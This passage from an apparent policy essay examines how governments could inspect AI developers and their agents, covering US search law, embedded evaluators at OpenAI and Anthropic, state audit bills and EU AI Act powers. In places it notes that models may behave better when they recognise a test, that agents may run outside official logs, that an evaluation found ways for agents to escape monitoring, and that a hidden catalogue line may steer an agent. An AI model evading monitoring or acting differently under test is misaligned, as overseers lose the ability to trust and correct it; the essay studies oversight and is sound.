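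The Federal Reserve published its own review seven weeks later. In late 2021, examiners had reported serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for a sudden loss of deposits. In summer 2022 they lowered its ratings for management and began to draft an agreement that would have required it to fix its problems. The bank failed more than seven months later, before they had finished the draft. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

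The review blamed a slow, consensus-driven culture in which supervisors kept collecting evidence before they acted. It also found that when the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions in April 2022, which lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. In October 2025, its Board announced a further cut of about 30 percent in its supervision division, to around 350 people by the end of 2026, not counting examiners at the regional Reserve Banks.

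### Standards for agents

The inspectors at Davis-Besse and Upper Big Branch at least had agreed measurements. A mine must switch off electrical equipment at a working face when methane reaches 1 percent of the air, and anyone with a working detector will get the same reading. Some facts about AI agents are almost as easy to check, such as whether a person approved an order, whether the monitoring software was running, or whether the log is complete. An inspector could cite the hospital for an unapproved glove order as confidently as a mine inspector cites a mine for excess methane.

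Even with probes, inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether a model is deceptive, or likely to become so when it has more responsibility. Inspectors who went beyond simple facts would work more like bank examiners, judging whether a developer understands its own risks, and could expect the same disputes and delays. They should also expect developers to adjust their tests when the results are inconvenient, as Silicon Valley Bank did with its model. A law could require developers to report every such change and the results from the old version.

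Even a good measurement can mislead officials if they assume that anything within the legal limit is safe. Suppose a regulator let agents skip no more than one required approval in a thousand. A developer whose agents skipped one in five thousand would pass. But if they had skipped only one in fifty thousand the year before, the tenfold increase might matter more than staying within the limit, as the rise in leakage did at Davis-Besse.

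The NRC's trouble with proof would probably be worse for AI. An agency might suspect that a model was concealing something but be unable to prove it without taking the model out of service for tests, while the developer lost millions of dollars a day. The mine law deals with this by letting an inspector clear a dangerous area first and hear the operator's objections afterwards. For AI, Congress could list in advance the findings that justify briefly suspending an agent, such as disabled monitoring or a gap in the logs. Giving one inspector that power over a service that hospitals depend on would be risky, but wrongly suspending a developer's internal agents would do less harm.

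Agencies also have to decide who learns what inspectors find. Keeping findings confidential, as bank examiners do, has advantages for AI, since publishing them could expose trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to attackers. But because bank findings were secret, nobody outside Silicon Valley Bank and its regulators could ask why it had 31 open warnings. An AI agency could keep the details confidential and publish the number of open findings for each developer and the age of the oldest.

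### Hiring people who understand what they see

The inspectors at Davis-Besse had plenty of access but lacked one piece of specialist knowledge. An AI agency could fail in the same way, because the relevant knowledge changes within months and most of the people who have it work for the companies the agency would inspect.

An agency that inspected AI developers would not need many people. If there were ten licensed developers and the government inspected each as intensively as the NRC inspected a nuclear site before the cuts, the inspections would take about 20,000 hours a year, or the work of ten full-time inspectors. Preparation, training and specialist support might triple that. The agency would be far smaller than MSHA, so each vacancy would remove a larger share of its capacity.

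Older inspection regimes deliberately recruit from industry. Under the mine law, MSHA must prefer inspectors with at least five years of practical mining experience, and some NRC resident inspectors come from nuclear companies or the Navy. Mine inspectors' salaries can compete with what mines pay, but leading AI researchers earn many times the normal federal maximum. Congress could let an AI agency set its own pay scale, as bank regulators do.

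Congress gave the NRC new powers in 2024 to hire directly, raise pay and award bonuses, but GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that two years later the agency had used only the bonuses, giving 18 employees a total of $335,000. From July 2024 through June 2026, its staff fell by about 500, mostly through voluntary retirement. Officials said they were waiting for a workforce planning tool, which was late.

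An AI agency could borrow experts for a year or two or send in embedded evaluators, but either group might be tempted by future jobs with the developers they inspect. Bank examiners face the same temptation, and the one-year ban on such moves is a mild restriction. A year's wait would do little to deter someone who could multiply his salary by joining a developer he had just inspected.

Rotating inspectors between AI developers could expose trade secrets. A resident inspector who moves from one reactor to another brings useful knowledge and few commercial secrets, but an inspector who moves from one AI developer to its main rival knows the first company's training methods. Yet comparing companies is one of the most useful things an inspector can do. At Davis-Besse, the strongest evidence of a leak came from other reactors. One answer is to keep each inspection team with a developer for a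 few years and have a small central group compare the teams' findings without taking part in any inspections. That group would hold every developer's secrets, so it would need the tightest security.

### What replaces surprise

Mine inspectors arrive unannounced so that they can see a mine before the company changes conditions inside. At Upper Big Branch, the distance between the gate and the coal face gave the company time to make changes anyway. An AI developer's engineers could act even faster, and seizing telephones would do little to prevent a warning, because employees and agents could send one through any of the developer's systems.

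Inspectors of AI can instead examine records of past activity. Once a developer has given the agency fingerprints of its logs, it gains little from advance notice of an inspection. The inspector can still surprise the developer by choosing which sessions to examine after the fingerprints are submitted. MSHA can't do the same for methane, which leaves no trace once the fans are running.

A developer could still run agents outside its official logs, much as Upper Big Branch kept a second set of books. To find those agents, inspectors need a source that the company's record-keepers don't control. Computing use is a good candidate. If a data centre's records suggest that a developer's agents processed 10 billion tokens in a week and the logs contain 8 billion, the developer has to explain the other 2 billion. The estimate would be rough and the gap might have an innocent cause, but inspectors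 could use it to decide where to look.

Inspectors would still need surprise when they test a running model, because it may behave better if it recognises the test. The NRC's rule against announcing an inspector's arrival could apply here almost word for word. The developer would have to pass the inspector's requests to the model in the same form as ordinary work, without a special account name or a note in the prompt. The inspector would also have to make the requests themselves realistic, which may be harder. A supply manager's order for gloves contains old product codes, abbreviations and half-finished sentences, and a model that has processed thousands of such orders may detect a test if the order is too tidy.

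## Access by consent, licence condition or private evaluator

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study its models from inside the company. Because the company consented, nobody had to decide first whether AI is a closely regulated industry. Officials can also get access by consent, make inspection a condition of a licence, or leave it to private evaluators. The Fourth Amendment restricts private evaluators only when they act for the government.

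### When a company agrees

Officials don't need a warrant if someone with authority over the place or the records voluntarily agrees to the search. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to look at all the circumstances when deciding whether consent was voluntary. The person doesn't have to know that he may refuse, but if he does, that helps the government show his consent was voluntary. An AI company with a large legal department would have difficulty claiming it didn't know it could refuse.

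Consent isn't valid if officials get it by claiming a power they don't have. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told an elderly woman that they had a warrant to search her house, and she let them in. The prosecution later relied on her consent instead of the warrant. The Court held that giving way to a claim of authority isn't consent. A developer's consent would be invalid for the same reason if an inspector got it by wrongly saying that the law already required the developer to open its logs.

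A company can also limit or withdraw its consent, which makes consent least reliable with the companies that most need inspecting. For example, a developer could show an inspector its monitoring software but not its training data, and end the inspection when the questions became awkward.

A company can't always consent for its customers. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let the police into a guest's room, and the Court held that only the guest could have agreed to the search. A developer can let inspectors read the logs of agents it runs for its own work, but it probably can't waive the privacy of a pregnant patient whose messages to a hospital's agent are stored on its servers.

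### The June 2026 order on reviews before release

The federal government's main programme for reviewing new models relies on consent. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days that focuses on hacking abilities and other threats to national security (HSF Kramer, 2026). The order states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit.

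Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards. It did so even though Anthropic had given officials a preview of its latest model and worked with them on the risks. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it switched the models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

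HSF Kramer doubt that the review is voluntary and think a developer that stays out of it runs a significant risk. But a court might find that a developer in the programme had consented. Judges generally treat a threat to do something lawful, such as applying for a warrant on good grounds, as less coercive than a bluff. Whether the consent was valid might therefore depend on whether the Commerce Department could lawfully have restricted the model anyway, and Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than ask a judge to decide that question. Its case would also have been an awkward test of coercion, because the controls applied to a company that had already cooperated.

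The order covers models only before release, so officials cannot use it to see what agents do afterwards, either at the developer or at the hospital.

### Inspection as the price of a licence

A government that can't count on consent may offer companies something in exchange for it. The case for allowing this is strongest where the company has no right to what it receives. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts. The Supreme Court held that he had given up any claim to privacy in the records of that work, although it later vacated the judgment on other grounds. An agency that buys an AI agent could likewise insist on seeing the agent's logs. This condition would apply only to the government's suppliers, and only to their government work.

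Hospitals already accept inspection as a condition of being paid by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. They must meet federal standards, and most prove that they do by letting a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, send surveyors without notice. If Medicare's standards required a hospital to log its agents' actions and the approvals behind them, a surveyor could check the glove order without relying on the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. This may be the easiest way to inspect agents at hospitals.

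A licence to train frontier models is harder to defend, since developers can now train them without permission. The objection comes from the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars the government from withholding a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right. Otherwise, a legislature might require a licence for every trade and make each one conditional on waiving Fourth Amendment rights.

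Courts haven't applied the doctrine consistently to searches. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), a New York mother faced losing her welfare payments because she wouldn't let a caseworker into her home. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the home-visit requirement, partly because refusing the visit was not a crime. The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *United States v. Scott* (2006). A Nevada man had agreed to drug tests and home searches to get out of jail before trial, and the court held that his agreement did not by itself make them lawful. The judge in the Kansas kennel case took much the same view of the state's yearly licence.

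Property cases help to show how courts might treat conditions on AI licences. Under *Monsanto*, the government can attach conditions to a pesticide registration. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to let the government take part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest. Selling produce, it wrote, is "not a special governmental benefit that the Government may hold hostage". It distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that its models are more like raisins than pesticides, but officials would have the better argument if they could prove the models were dangerous.

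*Cedar Point*, the case about union organisers on farms, also supports inspection as a licence condition. The Supreme Court said the government should have little difficulty justifying a permit or licence that depends on access for reasonable health and safety inspections. However, it was discussing when access counts as a taking of property, not when a search needs a warrant. Its statement also covers only reasonable inspections. If a licence condition is valid only when the inspection would be reasonable without it, the licensee's consent adds little. The licence would still be useful because it gives companies notice and helps to make the industry closely regulated.

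Congress may first give the government the power to block the release of unsafe AI models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this power. It could work much like a licence, since officials could refuse to clear a model until they had inspected it. The draft bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

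### The railway case

A private evaluator's inspection, like a cloud host's search of its customers' files, can count as a government search. The leading case on when that happens is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests for railway workers.

Federal rules required railways to take blood and urine from crews after serious accidents. Other rules merely allowed railways to test a worker who had broken certain safety rules, such as passing a stop signal. The government argued that a test under the optional rules was the railway's own business, so the Fourth Amendment did not apply. The Supreme Court disagreed, and pointed to several features of the rules:

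- They overrode state laws and union contracts that might have stopped the tests.
- A railway could not bargain away its power to test.
- The government was entitled to some of the samples and results.
- A worker who refused a test had to leave safety duties.

Together these features showed that the government had done more than passively allow the testing. It had made plain a strong preference for testing and "its desire to share the fruits of such intrusions". The Court did not say which features were essential, so a court could rule either way on a law with only one or two of them.

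The tests were searches, but the Court upheld them as reasonable without a warrant or any suspicion of the worker. It relied on the "special needs" doctrine, which can excuse officials from getting a warrant when they have a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would be impractical. Alcohol could leave a worker's blood while officials waited for a warrant. Railway workers also expected less privacy because their industry was heavily regulated for safety.

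Regulation alone does not turn a private body into part of the government. In *Moose Lodge No. 107 v. Irvis* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a state liquor licence did not turn a private club's refusal to serve a Black guest into an act of the state. In 2002 the Second Circuit similarly held that NASD, a private body that policed stockbrokers, was acting for itself when it demanded brokers' testimony, even though federal law required most brokers to join such a body.

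### Embedded evaluators

Current arrangements at AI companies differ greatly from the railway rules. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Evaluators had worked inside these companies before. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR described in October, found ways for an agent to escape monitoring. It also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns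 by trial and reward. OpenAI has since started monitoring them. Both companies could have refused these exercises, but the findings concerned safeguards that an inspector would want to check.

OpenAI announced its new agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's March visit to Anthropic with the two agreements whose public terms are most detailed.

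| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI reviews and approves | One person |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Three weeks |
| What they may examine | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints and data, test results, monitoring systems and what these have flagged | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI; raw written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Part of the monitoring and security systems for internal agents |
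| Publication | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information | One report, from which OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | METR published an account of the visit |

Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it plans to examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside OpenAI, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A government inspector would ask similar questions about internal states.

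METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access and can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the monitors' records. Goodfire, a company that interprets models' activations, will send researchers to help find faults during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

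Money is less of a concern with Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the lab nor its staff will take payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and desks. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under these terms, that committee will also receive the full, unredacted report, but nobody in government will.

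### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The pilots don't give employee-level access. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of that promise, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work. It also reported that other researchers thought this could prevent a definitive finding.

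OpenAI's defence, as far as it has made one, is that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs and that this is a first phase. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access early in 2027, though the details are not final. OpenAI also says the agreements carry out its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's stronger pledge.

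The limits on what evaluators can publish matter more than the number of desks they have. Transluce can test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. Internal models are often the most capable, and a federal inspection law should first cover the agents that run on them. Apollo will at least report on internal deployment, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The same rule would seriously hamper mine inspection, where a miner's complaint can bring an inspector at once.

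The terms also protect the evaluators. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it asked for but did not get. METR obtained better terms for a survey of several companies earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the companies had no right to approve the report.

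None of these evaluators is likely to count as a government actor. OpenAI negotiated the terms and can turn down requests, and no law entitles officials to the results, although the accord may show that the White House encouraged the agreements. If an agency started using the accord to demand unredacted reports, the arrangement would begin to look like the railway tests.

### Audits that the law requires

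Legislators are trying to make outside assessment compulsory. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with support from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a separate bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Its duties include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

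Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September creating a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems. Under *Moose Lodge*, registration shouldn't make an auditor a state actor. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, writes that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

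Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor of its choice, much as publicly traded American companies must have an accounting firm audit their books every year. The company picks the firm, signs a contract with it and can replace it. Courts have not generally treated these accountants as government officials.

The developer's best reply is that *Skinner* involved tests that the government only permitted, while these laws compel the audit. That is a fair point, and it is stronger if the auditor must send all its findings to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act could add another similarity to *Skinner*, because it would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the Court in *Skinner* gave weight to the fact that federal rules overrode state law. But those rules removed workers' protections against being tested. A statute that replaced one state's audit duty with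 a national one would be weaker evidence that the government was behind the search.

Legislators can reduce the risk by letting regulators receive the auditor's conclusions while the developer keeps the underlying logs. An official who wanted the logs could then seek them by subpoena or warrant.

### California's ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026 California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that goes beyond hired auditors. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the bill builds on SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law. She complains that nobody can tell whether any of the past year's incidents, including an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, met the state's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows came from companies that chose to publish it.

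The bill would make developers report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Developers would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would have to accept "state-assigned embedded evaluators".

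Because the evaluators would be "state-assigned", they would probably count as acting for the government. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private doctor acted for the state when he treated prisoners under a contract with North Carolina. Although he wasn't a regular state employee, he was doing the state's job with the state's authority. An evaluator whom California chose and placed inside a developer would be in much the same position. The case for state action would also be stronger than in *Skinner*, where some of the tests were optional for the railways. If "assigned" turned out to mean that developers picked and paid someone from the state's register, the evaluators would be closer to the Illinois auditors.

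A state actor needs a legal basis for the search, and the usual substitutes for a warrant fit this one badly.

- **Consent.** A developer that must admit the evaluator hasn't agreed voluntarily.
- **A licence condition.** Bauer-Kahan describes safety requirements and enforcement powers but no licence, so California would have no permit to attach the access to. It could add one, and would then face the objection that sank the kennel inspections.
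- **Special needs.** California could cite *Skinner*, since the evaluators' purpose is safety and not prosecution. But *Patel* required a chance of precompliance review even for inspections with such a purpose, and a developer has time to see a judge in a way that a train driver with alcohol in his blood does not.
- **Emergency.** This could support an order to disclose information during an attack. It can't support a permanent desk.

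If an evaluator could enter every day and access any system, and developers were penalized for refusing, the inspections would need the closely regulated exception. Frontier AI probably doesn't qualify for it yet. AB 1 would help it qualify a little by adding substantive safety rules, which SB 53 mostly lacks, but the clause that authorizes the evaluators' inspections could not count toward qualifying.

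California could avoid the problem by giving up a small part of that power. Like the tight version of the federal inspection law, the act could delay any penalty for refusal until a judge has ruled. The state could apply for administrative warrants for access to the building. A judge might not sign one for a twelve-month stay, since these warrants have normally covered visits, so a series of shorter ones would be safer. Reading users' conversations should still require a separate warrant.

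### How much assurance each arrangement gives

Legal access doesn't guarantee a reliable finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

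By that measure, Transluce's six-week review at OpenAI ranks near the bottom. OpenAI selects the evaluations that Transluce reviews, and Transluce has few ways to learn what it was not shown. Apollo's four-month review should give more confidence, because its team can compare what happened in training with the test results and with the model's behaviour inside the company. But Apollo still works from selected material, so a finding of no subversion would apply only to the records OpenAI supplied.

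ASSURE's evaluators would have the continuous presence that the upper levels require, but even years of it would not bring them to the top of the scale, because a developer could still run agents outside its logs. To find those agents, the evaluators would need computing records from cloud hosts, and Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions no duty for those companies.

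## Inspection powers over AI in European law

In the European Union, officials can inspect AI companies without anyone first deciding whether AI is a closely regulated industry. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much as older European laws regulate toys and lifts. It sets requirements according to the harm a system could do, and authorities in each member state check that systems on the market meet them. These authorities can demand records and enter business premises, and courts often review an inspection only afterwards.

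### Which agents must keep logs

The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that are part of products needing outside approval, such as many medical devices, and systems used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex, such as hiring or policing.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that builds the system or puts it into service under its own name) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the operator, which the Act calls a "deployer". Under Article 21, an authority can see the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

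The Act doesn't list the events that an agent must record. One line for each tool call and approval might be enough. Article 12 doesn't mention the model's written reasoning. The log format that Kainan and Hershman propose requires an ordered list of events but makes the model's name optional. Without the name, an inspector could not rerun the glove order to test whether the hidden catalogue line had influenced it.

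The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short if inspections are rare. The Act sets no schedule of visits like the one for American mines. If an authority inspected once a year and the operator kept logs only for the minimum period, about half of the year's logs would be gone.

Many agents won't have to keep logs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that buys gloves almost certainly isn't high-risk, but one that tells a pregnant patient whether her antidepressant is safe may well be, because European law treats much software with a medical purpose as a medical device.

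Even for high-risk systems, the logging duties have not started. They were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that July because the technical standards and many national authorities were behind schedule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the sensitive purposes in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. If the patient's agent is a medical device, the later date applies.

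### Unannounced visits and source code

Most of the national authorities' inspection powers come from a general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Market Surveillance Regulation. Article 14 includes the power to carry out unannounced on-site inspections. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, authorities may also enter any premises, land or vehicle that a business uses, and obtain product samples without identifying themselves. Each country decides whether its authorities can use these powers directly or must ask a court first.

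A company's main procedural rights apply after an inspection. Under Article 18, authorities must state the exact grounds for any order, explain how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing it. These rules presumably cover orders that follow an inspection, such as an order to withdraw a product, rather than the inspection itself, since ten days' warning would defeat the purpose of an unannounced visit.

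The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and lets authorities inspect them remotely. For high-risk systems, the Act's *Article 74* also gives authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as their work requires. They can see source code only if it is both necessary for judging whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documents have failed to settle the question.

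Article 74 of the AI Act sets stricter conditions for reading source code than Regulation AT, the abandoned American proposal that would have let officials read traders' code like any other business record. But the authority itself decides when it has exhausted the alternatives to reading the code, and the article does not require it to convince a judge.

Source code would be quite useful for inspecting the hospital's agent. It includes the software that holds a large order until a manager approves it, so an inspector could find out whether the agent had a way around that check. The inspector would learn much less from the code about why the model chose the expensive gloves, and Article 74 doesn't mention the model's weights.

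### The Commission as inspector

The European Commission's AI Office supervises some companies directly. Under the 2026 amendment, the Office alone oversees most AI systems built on a model that the provider or another company in its group developed. It also oversees AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If a hospital assembled its own agent from someone else's model, the national authority would remain responsible.

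The AI Office's inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in an earlier draft to those officials use to raid suspected cartels under competition law. The Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it may inspect before opening one.

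If a company resists an inspection that the Office has ordered, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. The company also risks daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover. But inspectors may enter only premises inside the Union. They could not enter a developer's headquarters in California and would have to rely on remote inspection or demands backed by fines.

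In countries that require a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the force the Office plans to use is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the Office suspects the company. But the judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, can review whether the Office's decision was lawful.

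The European Commission has separate powers over developers of general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance, but it must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

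In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified what access an evaluation could involve. It lists source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's employees can reach. On paper, this goes well beyond the access OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators that November.

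The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' work where the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. That would help keep the tests secret from the developer's engineers, but the developer would lose its own record of what the evaluators opened.

A developer might object that the Commission has gone beyond the Act. Article 92 mentions source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not weights, and the Commission may not add new powers when it fills in a law's details. The Commission would probably answer that some evaluations are impossible without weights, which is a good argument because "appropriate technical means and tools" is a broad phrase.

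The rules for outside experts are stricter than those for the embedded evaluators. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would therefore count against Apollo if the Commission considered appointing it to evaluate OpenAI's models in 2027.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission may also keep a model off the market because the developer appears to have broken the Act, without full proof and even before opening formal proceedings. Officials at the American nuclear regulator hesitated to close the Davis-Besse plant on similarly incomplete evidence.

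### What officials can check in December 2026

Most of the inspection powers started before the duties that inspectors would check.

| Power or duty | Who is subject to it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and operators of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Access to documents, data and source code (Article 74) | Providers of high-risk systems | In force, but the main high-risk duties have not begun |
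| Unannounced inspections (Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 14) | Businesses that make, sell or use AI systems covered by the Act | In force |
| AI Office inspections (Article 75a) | Mainly companies that build systems on their own models | In force |
| Information requests and model evaluations (Articles 91 and 92) | Developers of general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 |

A national inspector who visited a European hospital this month could check whether its agent tells patients they are dealing with AI, because that rule already applies. The inspector could also look for practices that the Act bans. But if the agent had kept no logs, the hospital would not have broken Article 26. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission can now enforce them.

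### When a court reviews the search afterwards

Human rights law limits these inspections. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Officials may interfere with this right only if the law allows it and doing so is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as public safety. All EU member states are parties to the Convention, and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the AI Office, contains a very similar right.

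The European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to workplaces in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992). Investigators had searched a lawyer's office to identify the author of an insulting letter to a judge. The Court held that a "home" can include a professional's office, because people can't always separate their work from their private lives. But it added that governments might have more freedom to interfere with business premises.

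In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the Court applied Article 8 to companies. French officials had raided road builders suspected of fixing prices without a warrant. Eurojus, an Italian law journal, quotes the Court as saying "the time has come" to protect companies' premises in certain circumstances. France lost largely because the officials alone had decided the number, length and scope of the inspections. The U.S. Supreme Court had objected to similar discretion in *Barlow's*.

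Neither judgment made a warrant compulsory. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials raided a large bakery in November 2003 on suspicion of a cartel. According to Mondaq, they fined it for refusing to let them examine its data in depth. The Court found a violation because no judge had authorised the raid and no court had properly reviewed it afterwards. Gibson Dunn (2014) explains that only effective review afterwards can make up for the missing warrant. That review must cover the facts that led officials to order the raid, not only whether the fine was correct.

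The Czech competition office stopped its raids after the judgment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*, it resumed them in March 2015 without any change in the law because it believed Czech courts could provide the review that had been missing. Only 14 member states, half of the total then, required a court's approval for competition raids, according to Wolters Kluwer's *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*.

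The European Court of Human Rights confirmed this approach on 18 March 2025 in *Case of BRD*, brought by a Romanian bank. Competition officials had inspected the bank unannounced and without a judge's permission. The Court accepted this because Romanian courts could later examine whether the inspection had been necessary and proportionate. It was much less satisfied with criminal investigators who had seized and searched two of the bank's computers on a prosecutor's decision, without an effective judicial check.

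Courts that review inspections afterwards can annul the orders behind them. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could inspect the German railway company without a warrant. But before the first inspection, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint that the inspection order didn't cover. They found documents relating to that complaint, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The Court annulled both later orders. A judge who reviewed only the first order before the inspection could not have known about the briefing.

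The weakness of court review after an inspection is that officials have already seen the developer's material. A court can order them to return a copied file or forbid them to use it as evidence, but it can't make them forget a training method. If thieves stole the developer's weights from a government computer, winning the case would not make the weights secret again.

### The hospital's agent in Europe and America

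Suppose that in 2029 an inspector suspects the hospital's agent of giving pregnant patients dangerous advice about their medicines. Suppose also that the agent counts as high-risk in Europe and that Congress has passed a law allowing inspections of such agents.

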